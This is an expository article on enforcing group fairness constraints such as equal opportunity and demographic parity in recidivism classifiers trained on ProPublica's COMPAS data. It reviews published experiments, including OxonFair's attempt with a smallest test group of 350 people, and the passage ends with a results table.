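# Enforcing Group Fairness on Small Racial Groups: What the COMPAS Recidivism Data Shows

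## The COMPAS data and what a fairness constraint asks of a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, here defendants into high and low risk. A group fairness constraint limits how much a classifier's results may differ between groups of people. In *OxonFair*, Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested their software toolkit for fairness constraints on defendants from Broward County, Florida. They required that recall, the share of re-arrested defendants whom the classifier had flagged as high risk, differ between racial groups by at most 2.5 percentage points. Only 350 people from the smallest group were available to check this limit, and they found most measures of fairness "unstable and difficult to enforce" with so small a group.

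The records come from the news organisation ProPublica, which in 2016 investigated COMPAS, a commercial product that scores defendants on their risk of committing new crimes. Barenstein (2019) recounts in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that the investigation helped set off research on algorithmic fairness.

### COMPAS in Broward County

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, a company now called equivant, first developed it in 1998. According to ProPublica's 2016 news story *Machine Bias*, the core COMPAS scores draw on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. The questions cover topics such as whether a parent ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, but none is about race. Northpointe does not disclose how it turns the answers into a score.

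Northpointe's manual, the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), explains that the score ranks a person from 1 to 10 against a reference population of other offenders. Someone with a 4 looks less risky than 60% of that population and more risky than 30%. An 8 therefore does not mean an 80% chance of a new crime. Northpointe calls scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

Broward's sheriff's office began using COMPAS in May 2008, hoping to relieve crowded jails by finding defendants whom judges could safely release before trial. ProPublica wrote that the county had since scored nearly everyone it arrested. An earlier evaluation by Florida State University researchers, *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (2010), makes that hard to believe, at least for the early years. The researchers found 9,408 assessments by pretrial staff in 2009, and 94,253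 jail bookings in just under eighteen months from January 2009. Adjusted for the different periods, their counts imply about one assessment for every seven bookings. Pretrial staff covered only the main jail, one of four booking sites. They did not score people who refused the interview, people likely to pay a low bond and leave, some of the women, or people whom the jail sent elsewhere for serious medical or mental health problems. The people with scores are therefore not a random sample of everyone arrested in the county, and a rate measured on them may not hold for the rest.

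### How ProPublica built its file

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the methods paper that accompanied the story, describes how the data was assembled. ProPublica made a public records request and received scores for all 18,610 people the county scored in 2013 and 2014. It dropped scores from parole, probation and other stages because Broward used COMPAS mainly to decide on release before trial, which left 11,757 people. ProPublica then looked up their criminal records through April 1, 2016 on the county clerk's website, matching people by name and date of birth, and added jail and prison records.

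The outcome to predict is re-arrest within two years. ProPublica counted a new criminal offence as re-arrest if it led to a jail booking and came after the offence behind the COMPAS score. It excluded traffic tickets, some municipal ordinance violations, arrests for missing a court hearing, and later charges for older crimes, but included misdemeanours as minor as driving with an expired licence. The two-year window comes from Northpointe's guide, which gives it as the period the recidivism score covers.

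To compare error rates over two years of follow-up, ProPublica set out to keep only defendants who were re-arrested within two years or had spent at least two years outside a correctional facility. Barenstein found that ProPublica did not apply the two-year cutoff to everyone, which left too many re-arrested people in the file. The resulting file has 7,214 rows, one per defendant, and most of the fairness experiments start from it.

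A re-arrest records what police and prosecutors did, and only indirectly what the defendant did. Elements of Data Science's *Predicting Crime*, a teaching notebook that rebuilds ProPublica's tables from the file, points out that most crimes never lead to a charge, and that the chance of a charge depends on where police patrol, whom they arrest and whether witnesses cooperate. All of these probably vary with the defendant's race. A defendant listed as wrongly flagged may have committed an unrecorded crime. No fairness constraint computed from the file can correct for this, because it treats the recorded outcome as the truth.

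### Counts and error rates by group

ProPublica turned the ten-point score into a yes-or-no prediction by counting medium and high scores as predictions of re-arrest. It did so because, according to Northpointe, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. Below, "flagged" means a medium or high score, which is 5 or more.

Each defendant then falls into one of four cells. A true positive is a flagged person who was re-arrested, and a false positive is a flagged person who was not. A false negative is an unflagged person who was re-arrested, and a true negative is an unflagged person who was not. ProPublica published these four counts for all defendants, for Black defendants and for white defendants. It did not publish them for the remaining defendants, whom the file lists as neither African-American nor Caucasian, but subtracting the Black and white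 counts from the totals gives them.

| Group | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 2,035 | 1,216 | 1,282 | 2,681 | 7,214 |
| Black | 1,369 | 532 | 805 | 990 | 3,696 |
| White | 505 | 461 | 349 | 1,139 | 2,454 |
| Pooled group (calculated) | 161 | 223 | 128 | 552 | 1,064 |

The race counts in *Predicting Crime* confirm that this pooled group has 1,064 people. The sheriff's office had recorded 637 of them as Hispanic, 377 as Other, 32 as Asian and 18 as Native American. Some papers call the whole group "Other", a label that only 377 people have in the file.

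The false positive rate is the share of people without a re-arrest whom the score had flagged. It was 44.85% for Black defendants (805 out of 1,795) and 23.45% for white defendants (349 out of 1,488). The false negative rate, the share of re-arrested people whom the score had missed, was lower for Black defendants (27.99%) than for white defendants (47.72%). These four percentages were ProPublica's main evidence that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe rejected that conclusion in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*.

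Recall is true positives divided by all re-arrested people, so recall and the false negative rate add up to 100%. The next table shows recall for the three groups, along with the base rate (the share of the group with a re-arrest) and the share of the group flagged. The pooled group's row and the shares flagged in all three groups are calculated from the counts above.

| Group | Base rate | Share flagged | Recall | False positive rate |
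|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 51.4% | 58.8% | 72.0% | 44.8% |
| White | 39.4% | 34.8% | 52.3% | 23.5% |
| Pooled group | 36.1% | 27.2% | 41.9% | 18.8% |

COMPAS had flagged 161 of the pooled group's 384 re-arrested members, or about 42%, and 128 of the 680 who were not re-arrested, or about 19%. Both rates are the lowest of the three groups. The widest difference in recall, 30 points, is between Black defendants and the pooled group, although the public argument over COMPAS has been about Black and white defendants.

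All of these rates depend on the score cutoff. When ProPublica flagged only the high scores, 8 to 10, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap narrowed by difference, from 21 points to 11, but widened by ratio, from about two to about three. Most of the constraints in the COMPAS experiments use the difference.

### Three constraints

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives the usual definitions. Here, Ŷ = 1 if the classifier flags a person, Y = 1 if the person is re-arrested, and A is the person's group.

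*Demographic parity* requires the share flagged, Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a), to be the same for every group a. Under COMPAS, this share differs by 24 percentage points between Black and white defendants and by 32 between Black defendants and the pooled group. Hardt and colleagues object that the requirement rules out even a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. In these data, a classifier that flagged exactly the people who were later re-arrested would flag 51% of Black defendants and 36% of the pooled group, so it would fail the requirement by 15 points.

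*Equal opportunity* requires recall to be the same for every group, meaning that Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) must not depend on a. A perfect predictor meets this requirement because its recall is 100% in every group. The recall of COMPAS varies by group, at 72%, 52% and 42%.

*Equalized odds* requires groups to have equal recall and equal false positive rates, so that among people with the same outcome, the prediction carries no information about group. COMPAS meets neither condition. The false positive rates for white defendants and the pooled group differ by less than 5 points, but their recall differs by 10.

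In practice, a fairness constraint allows a gap, the measured difference between groups, up to a tolerance such as 2.5 points. Three groups have three pairwise differences, which must be combined into one gap. Delaney and colleagues' toolkit can use either the largest or the average. For recall under COMPAS, the largest is 30 points and the average is 20. With three groups, the average is always two-thirds of the largest, so an average gap of 2.5 points allows a largest gap of 3.75 points. Delaney and colleagues used the average in their experiment with 350 people.

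Equal opportunity protects different people in criminal justice than in lending, one of Hardt and colleagues' main examples. They had in mind a positive outcome that is good for the person, such as repaying a loan, so equal opportunity meant that people who would repay had the same chance of getting the loan, whatever their group. In the COMPAS data the positive outcome is re-arrest, and a flag may count against release. Equal recall then means that the classifier catches the same share of future re-arrests in every group. It does not constrain how often the classifier flags people who are never re-arrested, the people ProPublica was most worried about. An equal false positive rate would be closer to Hardt and colleagues' idea, but most toolkits apply the original formula with re-arrest as the positive outcome.

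One can close a gap in recall by raising the lower rate, lowering the higher one, or both. Raising the pooled group's recall from 42% to the 72% for Black defendants would mean flagging roughly 115 more of its 384 re-arrested members. Nobody knows in advance who will be re-arrested, so in practice one lowers the threshold for the whole group, which also flags some of the 680 members who were not re-arrested. Raising the threshold for Black defendants instead spares some of them a false flag but misses more re-arrests. Delaney and colleagues observe that methods that maximize accuracy tend to raise recall for some groups and lower it for others. In cancer screening, lower recall plainly harms the group concerned, but it is less clear whether it harms defendants.

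Hardt and colleagues stated all this for a population whose rates are known. They noted that with two groups and two outcomes only eight numbers matter, and that these can be estimated "to very high accuracy" if groups and outcomes are reasonably well balanced, so they ignored sampling error. That was a fair simplification for a paper introducing a definition, but it suits the COMPAS data less well because re-arrested members of the pooled group, the only people used to calculate that group's recall, make up 5% of the file.

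### Training a new classifier on the same records

ProPublica evaluated an existing score. Most later experiments with its file leave out the COMPAS score, train a new classifier to predict re-arrest from the other columns, and test whether that classifier can satisfy a fairness constraint. OpenML's *compas-two-years* (2019), a version prepared for this purpose, cuts ProPublica's 53 columns to 14, among them sex, age and counts of juvenile offences, with re-arrest within two years as the target. Because these experiments don't use Northpointe's formula, their results are evidence about a fairness method and only very indirectly about COMPAS.

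The new classifiers are about as accurate as the old score. With ProPublica's threshold, COMPAS classified 65% of defendants correctly, a figure calculated from the table for all defendants. ProPublica's often-quoted 61% is the share of flagged people who were re-arrested. Delaney and colleagues trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and before they imposed any constraint it classified 66% of the people in their test data correctly.

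Test data are records that the researcher sets aside at the start and uses only to measure the finished classifier. The classifier learns from the training data and can overfit them, which means that it picks up accidents of those records that do not recur in new ones. Overfitting makes fairness measurements on the training data especially misleading. A classifier that has memorised its training data makes no errors on them, so its recall is 100% for every group and the gap is zero. Delaney and colleagues show this with a decision tree trained on the Adult data, census records on income that researchers often use for such tests. When they used Fairlearn, another toolkit, to impose equal opportunity on the training data, the gap in recall was 0 on the training data and 8.8 points on the test data.

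A third portion, the validation data, helps with this. The classifier does not learn from these records directly, so its errors on them resemble its errors on new people, and the researcher can use these records to adjust the classifier before the final test. In one comparison on the Adult data, Delaney and colleagues used 50% of the records for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. Setting aside validation data leaves fewer records for training and testing. With the COMPAS data, they judged that they had too few records to set any aside for validation, and imposed the constraint on the training data.

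Of the 350 people in their test set, about 126 would have been re-arrested at the pooled group's base rate. Recall is calculated only from those 126, so one more or one fewer correct prediction among them changes it by 0.8 points. The full tolerance of 2.5 points corresponds to about three people.

Researchers can try to close the gap between groups at any of three stages. *Pre-processing* changes the data before training, for example by giving some records more weight or generating artificial records for a group that has few. Researchers then train the classifier as usual and can only find out afterwards whether the gap has closed.

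*In-processing* changes the training itself. One method adds a penalty for unequal rates to the quantity that training minimizes. Fairlearn's main method instead retrains the classifier repeatedly, each time changing how much an error on a given record counts, to bring the gap on the training data within the tolerance. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, an online teaching text, notes that the boundaries between the stages are not sharp and that resampling the data, for example, falls between pre-processing and in-processing.

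*Post-processing* adjusts a trained classifier's outputs without changing the classifier. Hardt and colleagues proposed their method in this form, and OxonFair is a version of it. The classifier gives each person a score and flags those who score above their group's threshold. OxonFair tries many combinations of thresholds, computes the four counts for every group under each, and keeps the most accurate combination that meets the constraint. One threshold per group is enough to equalize recall but usually not enough for equalized odds, because a single threshold fixes recall and the false positive rate together. Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomizing some decisions.

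Separate thresholds mean that two defendants with the same score can get different results because of their race. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of positive discrimination and that it will be legally or ethically inappropriate in many settings. Separate thresholds also require knowing each person's group when the decision is made. Where that information is missing, their toolkit predicts it with a second classifier, as it did in the COMPAS experiment, so some defendants get the wrong group's threshold.

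## Equalizing errors between Black and white defendants

Black and white defendants make up 85% of ProPublica's file, or 6,150 of the 7,214 people. Each group has thousands of members, so a rate such as recall is calculated from many cases, and a constraint on it is most likely to hold for new people. These two groups are therefore the baseline for judging how the same kind of method works on a much smaller group.

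### ProPublica's charge and Northpointe's reply

In 2016 ProPublica called the software "biased against blacks", mainly because of the unequal false positive and false negative rates given above. The charge is strongest from the defendant's point of view. Defendants of any race who would not reoffend have good reason not to want to be flagged, and the Black defendants among them were almost twice as likely to be flagged as the white defendants.

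Differences in criminal history do not obviously explain this disparity. ProPublica fitted a logistic regression, a model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several factors at once, to data on 6,172 defendants. Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants with the same age, sex, prior crimes, seriousness of charge and later re-arrest. But the regression left out most of what the COMPAS questionnaire covers, such as whether a parent had been jailed, and those answers could account for some of the 45%. A similar pattern appeared with a different instrument in the 2006 study from which ProPublica took its method of comparing error rates. Staff had used that instrument to score 532 men in a work-release program, and it wrongly classified 42.7% of the African Americans and 27.7% of the white men as high risk.

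Northpointe replied that these were the wrong rates to compare. A judge sees a flag without knowing who will be re-arrested, so Northpointe argued that a flag should mean the same thing for everyone. This calls for comparing the positive predictive value, or PPV, which is the share of flagged people who were re-arrested. It was 63% for Black defendants (1,369 out of 2,174) and 59% for white defendants (505 out of 854). If COMPAS had exaggerated the risk of Black defendants, those it flagged should have been re-arrested less often than flagged white defendants, but they were re-arrested slightly more often. Black defendants with low scores were also re-arrested more often than white defendants with low scores (35% versus 29%, calculated from ProPublica's counts). By Northpointe's standard, these differences disadvantage white defendants.

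ProPublica's own analysis supports part of this reply. When it compared two defendants of the same race, the one who was re-arrested had the higher score 62.5% of the time for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants. But the gap between high-risk and low-risk defendants was smaller among Black defendants. High-risk Black defendants were 2.99 times as likely to be re-arrested as low-risk ones, compared with 3.61 times for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the score performs differently by race, but this difference is weak support for that conclusion because it fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

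The two sides agreed on the counts but disagreed about which rates should be equal. This raises the question of why a better score could not equalize them all.

### Why the rates cannot all be equal

In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2016), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out an identity that ties the disputed rates together. With p for a group's base rate, it reads:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × recall

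FPR is the false positive rate. Among flagged people, the ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Multiplying this ratio by the number of true positives, which is recall times the number of re-arrested people, gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the number of people who were not re-arrested gives the FPR. The formula therefore includes the ratio of re-arrested to not re-arrested people, which is p / (1 − p).

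The next table applies the identity to ProPublica's counts. All its figures are calculated.

| Group | p / (1 − p) | (1 − PPV) / PPV | Recall | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 0.448 |
| White | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 0.235 |

The products necessarily match the false positive rates that ProPublica published. The table also shows why the false positive rate for Black defendants is 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63, and the higher recall for Black defendants contributes a factor of 1.38. Their slightly higher PPV reduces the disparity, with a factor of 0.85.

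If a score had the same PPV and recall in both groups, the false positive rate would still be 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, because the groups' re-arrest rates differ. With the PPV (61%) and recall (63%) that COMPAS had for all defendants together, the false positive rates would be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Equalizing the recall and false positive rate instead would make the PPV unequal. If both groups had the overall recall of 63% and false positive rate of 32%, then 67% of flagged Black defendants and 56% of flagged white defendants would be re-arrested. A judge who treated those flags alike would be harder on white defendants than their risk warranted.

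When base rates differ, ProPublica's standard and Northpointe's cannot both be met exactly unless the classifier's flags are never wrong or it catches no one who reoffends. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores in the same year.

The identity does not make every disparity in COMPAS unavoidable. It did not require recall to differ by 20 points, and without that difference the gap in false positive rates would have been smaller. It also does not determine which rates ought to be equal. It means only that a developer who equalizes error rates has to accept that a flag implies a different chance of reoffending in each group. The experiments below equalize error rates, except where they equalize the share of people flagged.

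### A logistic regression with limits on its errors

In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) built the limit on unequal errors into the training of a logistic regression classifier. The classifier draws a boundary through the data and flags everyone on one side. Each person has a signed distance d from the boundary, which is positive on the flagged side.

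It is hard to constrain error rates directly, because the resulting optimization problem is not convex and ordinary solvers may miss the best answer. Zafar and colleagues therefore constrained a stand-in, the covariance between group membership and misclassification. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. To limit false positives, they assign each person a number g. For someone whom the classifier flags and who is not re-arrested, g is −d, so a worse mistake gives a more negative number. For everyone else g is 0. Writing z for the person's group (0 or 1), z̄ for the average of z, and N for the number of training records, they require that

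(1/N) Σ (z − z̄) g

lie between −c and c, where c is a limit that the researcher chooses. The sum works out to the product of the two groups' shares of the data and the difference between their average values of g. It is zero when the two groups have the same average. For false negatives, the method does the same with re-arrested people whom the classifier misses.

Zero covariance does not guarantee equal error rates, because g measures people's distance from the boundary, while error rates only count how many people are misclassified. In *Fairness Constraints*, a longer version of the work, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019) give an artificial example in which one woman is far on the positive side of the boundary and five are just on the negative side. Her distance offsets theirs, so the covariance is zero, although half of the men and only a sixth of the women get the positive result.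 The 2017 formula also averages g over the whole group, including re-arrested people, who cannot be false positives. Groups with different base rates can therefore have zero covariance and unequal false positive rates.

For the COMPAS experiment, Zafar and colleagues kept 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants and five features: age band, sex, race, number of prior offences and degree of the charge. They split the data in half at random five times, trained on one half, tested on the other, and averaged the results. Without a constraint, the classifier was right for 66.8% of defendants. Its false positive rate was 35% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants, and its recall was 69% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. This simple classifier's recall gap was 30 points, compared with 20 for COMPAS.

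The table gives the results of the 2017 and 2019 versions in percentage points. A positive gap means a higher rate for Black defendants. Recall gaps are converted from the published false negative rates. The last row gives results for Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method, which sets separate thresholds for each group. Zafar and colleagues ran it for comparison.

| Constraint | Accuracy, 2017 | False positive gap, 2017 | Recall gap, 2017 | Accuracy, 2019 | False positive gap, 2019 | Recall gap, 2019 |
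|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 18 | 30 | 66.4% | 18 | 29 |
| False positives | 66.0% | 6 | 14 | 65.3% | 3 | 10 |
| False negatives | 66.2% | 3 | 10 | 65.6% | −5 | 1 |
| Both | 66.1% | 3 | 11 | 65.4% | −2 | 3 |
| Both, by thresholds | 64.5% | −1 | 1 | 63.2% | 2 | −1 |

In 2017 the constraint on both kinds of error cut the false positive gap from 18 percentage points to 3 and the recall gap from 30 to 11. It lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, which meant about 18 more wrong predictions among the 2,639 people in a test half. Separate thresholds nearly closed both gaps but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, or about 61 more wrong predictions.

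Constraining the gap in one error rate also narrowed the gap in the other. Black defendants had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate, both because they were flagged more often, so flagging them less often or white defendants more often narrows both gaps. In 2017, the constraint on false negatives even left a smaller false positive gap than the constraint on false positives did, which suggests that the covariance tracks the error rates only loosely.

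Lack of data cannot fully explain why the recall gap stayed at 11 points in the 2017 experiment. Zafar and colleagues thought that 2,639 training examples were probably too few to estimate the covariance robustly. They expected their method to need more data than Hardt and colleagues' thresholds because it uses all the features, while the thresholds use only one score per person. This is plausible, but they did not test it by adding data, and 2,639 people is not a small number for five features. Two years later, Zafar and colleagues repeated the experiment on a COMPAS sample of practically the same size, 5,287 people, and reduced the recall gap to 3 points with both constraints in place.

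The 2019 version also found similar gaps on the training and test data, so this classifier showed little sign of overfitting to the constraint. Some methods were erratic even with large groups. Both versions include a simple alternative that repeatedly retrains the classifier, increasing the penalty on errors for the group that fares worse. With both constraints, this method had an accuracy of 66.0% and gaps of 1 and 9 points in 2017. In 2019 its accuracy was 61.5%, and it overcorrected, so that the false positive rate was 19 points higher for white defendants and recall was 13 points higher.

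The smallest differences between methods in the table could easily be due to chance. A test half contains about 411 re-arrested white defendants, so a one-point difference in recall amounts to roughly four people.

### A neural network with equal recall

A neural network can fit more complicated patterns than logistic regression, so it has more ways to satisfy a constraint on the training data and more room to overfit. *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints* (Chen, Wang and Kolar, 2020) trained a small network with 201 hidden units to predict re-arrest, and required equal recall for Black and white defendants. It used 70% of 6,172 records for training and the rest for testing.

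Chen and colleagues' method penalizes the network for violating the constraint. Training repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce its prediction error plus the current penalty, then raises the penalty if the violation remains. In the COMPAS experiment, training never converged. The network kept overshooting, with recall too high first for one group and then for the other. Chen and colleagues made use of this oscillation by saving versions of the network during training and drawing one at random for each prediction. If one saved version has high recall for Black defendants and another for white defendants, average recall over the draws can be equal for the two groups.

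The table shows recall for each group. The gaps are calculated, with a positive sign where recall is higher for Black defendants.

| Classifier | Training recall, Black / white | Training gap | Test recall, Black / white | Test gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 59.1% / 39.6% | 19.5 | 50.0% / 28.9% | 21.1 | 65.6% |
| Random draw from two versions | 55.6% / 55.4% | 0.2 | 48.8% / 41.4% | 7.4 | 66.0% |
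| Random draw from all saved versions | 49.9% / 52.0% | −2.1 | 46.3% / 41.0% | 5.3 | 63.4% |
| Last version only | 71.7% / 46.0% | 25.7 | 66.1% / 36.8% | 29.3 | 67.2% |

Drawing at random between two versions satisfied the constraint almost perfectly on the training data. On new people, it missed the constraint by 7.4 points but still removed about two-thirds of the original test gap. In the last version, which had no randomness, the gap was wider than with no constraint.

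Chen and colleagues concluded that they had treated the groups fairly without losing any predictive power. Overall accuracy held up for the draw from two versions, but accuracy for white defendants fell from 67.6% to 64.9%. The gap closed mostly because the classifier correctly identified more re-arrested white defendants. The results come from a single random split of the data. If that split was representative, the test part had about 250 re-arrested white defendants, so another split might have given a noticeably different gap.

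Chen and colleagues acknowledge an objection to the random draw itself. Even with equal recall across groups, a defendant can fare worse than another with an identical record because of bad luck, which conflicts with the principle that similar people should receive similar outcomes.

Their sample also seems to include people of other races. ProPublica's sample of the same size included 894 people who were neither Black nor white, and overall test accuracy for the draw from two versions, 66.0%, is higher than for either Black or white defendants. The constraint didn't cover people of other races, so the network could be fitted to them for accuracy alone.

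### White and non-white defendants

Another way to deal with the remaining people is to merge them with a larger group. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) does this by dividing the people in the COMPAS data into white and non-white. Its post-processing method, FairBayes, first trains an ordinary classifier to estimate each person's probability of re-arrest, and then chooses a threshold for each group.

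Without a constraint, the most accurate rule is to flag everyone whose probability is above one half. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues had proved in 2017 that under several fairness constraints the most accurate rule still uses thresholds, one for each group, but they left the thresholds unspecified. Zeng and colleagues worked them out. For equal opportunity, let q₁ be the share of all people who belong to the group with the higher recall and are re-arrested, and q₀ the same for the other group. The best thresholds are then

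q₁ / (2q₁ − t) and q₀ / (2q₀ + t)

where a single number t controls both. At t = 0 both thresholds are one half. As t grows, the first rises and the second falls, and FairBayes searches for the value at which the recall gap just meets the tolerance.

Awkwardly, the formula makes the largest adjustment for the group with the least data to set its threshold. Because q is smaller for a small group, the same t moves its threshold further. That makes sense if the aim is accuracy, since a large change for few people causes fewer errors than a moderate change for many. In ProPublica's file, t = 0.05 would put the threshold at 54% for non-white defendants and 42% for white defendants. Separating the pooled group from everyone else would instead give 34% for the pooled group and 53% for the rest, at the same t. These thresholds are calculated from the counts and only illustrate the formula.

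Zeng and colleagues ran FairBayes on the COMPAS data with a tolerance of zero. The gap on the test data averaged 0.7 points for demographic parity, with 65.1% accuracy, and 2.9 points for equal opportunity, with 64.7% accuracy. A competing method that builds the constraint into training had a slightly smaller equal opportunity gap (2.3 points) and slightly lower accuracy (64.3%). Adversarial training, in which a second model predicts a person's group from the classifier's output, left a gap of 15.6 points.

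Recall was harder to equalize than the share flagged, plausibly because it depends only on re-arrested people, who make up less than half of the data. The size of the dataset also seems to matter. With the same tolerance of zero, FairBayes left a recall gap of only about 1 point on two larger datasets, Adult and a set of law school admissions records. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the small size of the COMPAS data may have made their probability estimates less accurate.

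They repeated each experiment 20 times and report a standard deviation of 1.3 points for the COMPAS recall gap. The repetitions differed only in the order in which the network processed the training records, so this figure does not include the variation that would come from testing on different people. Zeng and colleagues have since largely replaced this report with a 2024 paper that extends the theory to constraints imposed before and during training.

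Merging Black defendants with other non-white defendants makes the constraint easier to check but hides large differences in recall between them. Under COMPAS, recall for all non-white defendants is 67%, calculated from ProPublica's counts. This figure combines 72% for Black defendants with 42% for the others. A classifier could therefore have equal recall for white and non-white defendants even if recall differed by 30 points between Black and other non-white defendants.

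### What equal error rates cost in large groups

With thousands of people in each group, the better methods cut recall gaps of 20 to 30 points to between 1 and 7 points on new people, usually losing at most 3 points of accuracy. That reduction is far too large to be chance variation in the test data, but the methods did not reliably keep the gap within 2.5 points, the limit that Delaney and colleagues later set for three groups.

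Besides reducing accuracy, bringing error rates closer to equal, as ProPublica's standard requires, moves a classifier further from Northpointe's standard of equal PPVs. By Chouldechova's identity, a classifier with equal recall and equal false positive rates must have unequal PPVs when the groups' re-arrest rates differ. In the sample that Zafar and colleagues used in 2017, the odds of re-arrest among flagged people would then have to be 1.7 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. For example, if 55% of flagged white defendants were re-arrested, about 68% of flagged Black defendants would be, a gap of about 13 points compared with 4 for COMPAS.

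## Three racial groups, the smallest with 350 people in the test set

In 2024 Delaney and colleagues tried to make the pooled group match both Black and white defendants, which none of the experiments so far had required. They divided ProPublica's defendants into African-American, Caucasian and everyone else, trained XGBoost to predict re-arrest, and used OxonFair to impose eleven fairness limits, one at a time. *AutoML Framework for evaluating ML model fairness metrics*, AutoGluon's documentation for an earlier version of the toolkit, instead compares African-Americans with everyone else because many of the ethnic groups are "too small for reliable statistical estimation".

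The eleven measures come from SageMaker Clarify, Amazon's tool for detecting bias. For ten of them, Delaney and colleagues required a gap below 2.5%. The eleventh, disparate impact, is a ratio of the shares flagged, and they required it to exceed 97.5%. They imposed every limit on the training data and measured the result on the test data. A second classifier guessed each defendant's race, and the thresholds depended on that guess rather than on the recorded race.

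### How OxonFair sets the thresholds

Separate thresholds for each group are one of the oldest remedies for unequal rates, and *CAFP* (2026), which proposes a different kind of post-processing, still lists them among the most widely used. OxonFair flags a person x if

f(x) − t · G(x) ≥ 0

f(x) is the classifier's score, and t is a list of thresholds, one per group. G(x) is a list with a 1 in the position for the person's group and 0 everywhere else, so t · G(x) is the threshold for that group.

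To find good thresholds, OxonFair sorts each group's training records from highest score to lowest and goes down the list, keeping running counts of the people who were re-arrested and those who were not. If the threshold falls just below the tenth person, the counts at that point are the true positives and false positives. Subtracting each count from the group's total for that outcome gives the false negatives and true negatives. One pass through the list gives all four counts for every possible threshold.

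OxonFair then combines the thresholds across groups. With 100 candidate thresholds for each of three groups, there are a million combinations, but checking each one takes only a few additions because the program uses stored counts instead of rereading thousands of records. It searches a coarse grid first, then a finer one in the promising range. It keeps the most accurate combination that meets the limit, or the one that comes closest if none does.

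A made-up example with two groups shows how the search works. Group A has eight people, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.45, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Those who scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 were re-arrested. Group B has four people, with scores of 0.7, 0.45, 0.4 and 0.3, and those who scored 0.7 and 0.3 were re-arrested. The running counts give the following results.

| People flagged, from the top | Recall, A | Correct predictions, A | Recall, B | Correct predictions, B |
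|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4 | 0% | 2 |
| 1 | 25% | 5 | 50% | 3 |
| 2 | 50% | 6 | 50% | 2 |
| 3 | 75% | 7 | 50% | 1 |
| 4 | 75% | 6 | 100% | 2 |
| 5 | 75% | 5 | | |
| 6 | 100% | 6 | | |
| 7 | 100% | 5 | | |
| 8 | 100% | 4 | | |

A single threshold of 0.5 flags three people in A and one in B. It classifies 10 of the 12 people correctly, but recall is 75% in A and 50% in B. Of the 45 combinations of thresholds, only those with exactly equal recall meet a tolerance of 2.5 points. The best of these flags two people in A and one in B, which gives 50% recall in both groups and 9 correct predictions. The gap closes because the classifier misses one more re-arrested person in A, while nothing changes for B. OxonFair has an option that only allows the share of people flagged to rise. Here it would flag six people in A and all four in B, giving 100% recall in both groups and 8 correct predictions,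 though flagging more defendants may not be an improvement.

The example also shows how much can depend on one member of a small group. Suppose the person in B with a score of 0.7 had not been re-arrested. Recall in B could then only be 0% or 100%. The search would have two options: flag nobody, or flag six people in A and everyone in B. Either option would classify only 7 people correctly. One different outcome in B would therefore have changed the decision for two or four of the eight people in A, depending on the option.

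When a classifier predicts race, OxonFair applies the threshold for the predicted group but measures each group's results by recorded race. If the second classifier labels a Black defendant as white, that defendant gets the threshold for white defendants but still counts towards recall for Black defendants. The limit therefore applies to the groups as recorded, at least on the training data, where recorded race is available. Delaney and colleagues also describe a variant with an extra threshold for people whose highest group score is below two-thirds. In a separate COMPAS experiment with only two racial groups, this variant gave a better balance of accuracy and equal opportunity.

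### Eleven limits, one of them met

The next table gives the published results for the three groups, except in its last column, which is calculated from a test set size inferred below the table. "Ratio of flagged to re-arrested" is the number of people the classifier flagged divided by the number who were re-arrested. The row below it gives the number not flagged divided by the number not re-arrested.

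| What the measure compares between groups | Before | After | Change in correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged (demographic parity) | 0.1487 | 0.0971 | −97 |
| Share flagged, as a ratio (disparate impact) | 0.6683 | 0.7409 | −134 |
| Share flagged, adjusted for another factor | 0.1509 | 0.0732 | −83 |
| Recall (equal opportunity) | 0.1512 | 0.1052 | −117 |
| Ratio of flagged to re-arrested | 0.2319 | 0.1512 | −44 |
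| Ratio of not flagged to not re-arrested | 0.0486 | 0.0251 | −13 |
| Specificity (100% minus the false positive rate) | 0.0975 | 0.0641 | −2 |
| Ratio of false positives to false negatives | 0.2017 | 0.1051 | −1 |
| Acceptance rate (the PPV) | 0.0701 | 0.0666 | +3 |
| Rejection rate (share of unflagged people not re-arrested) | 0.0501 | 0.0502 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 0.0132 | 0.0064 | +10 |

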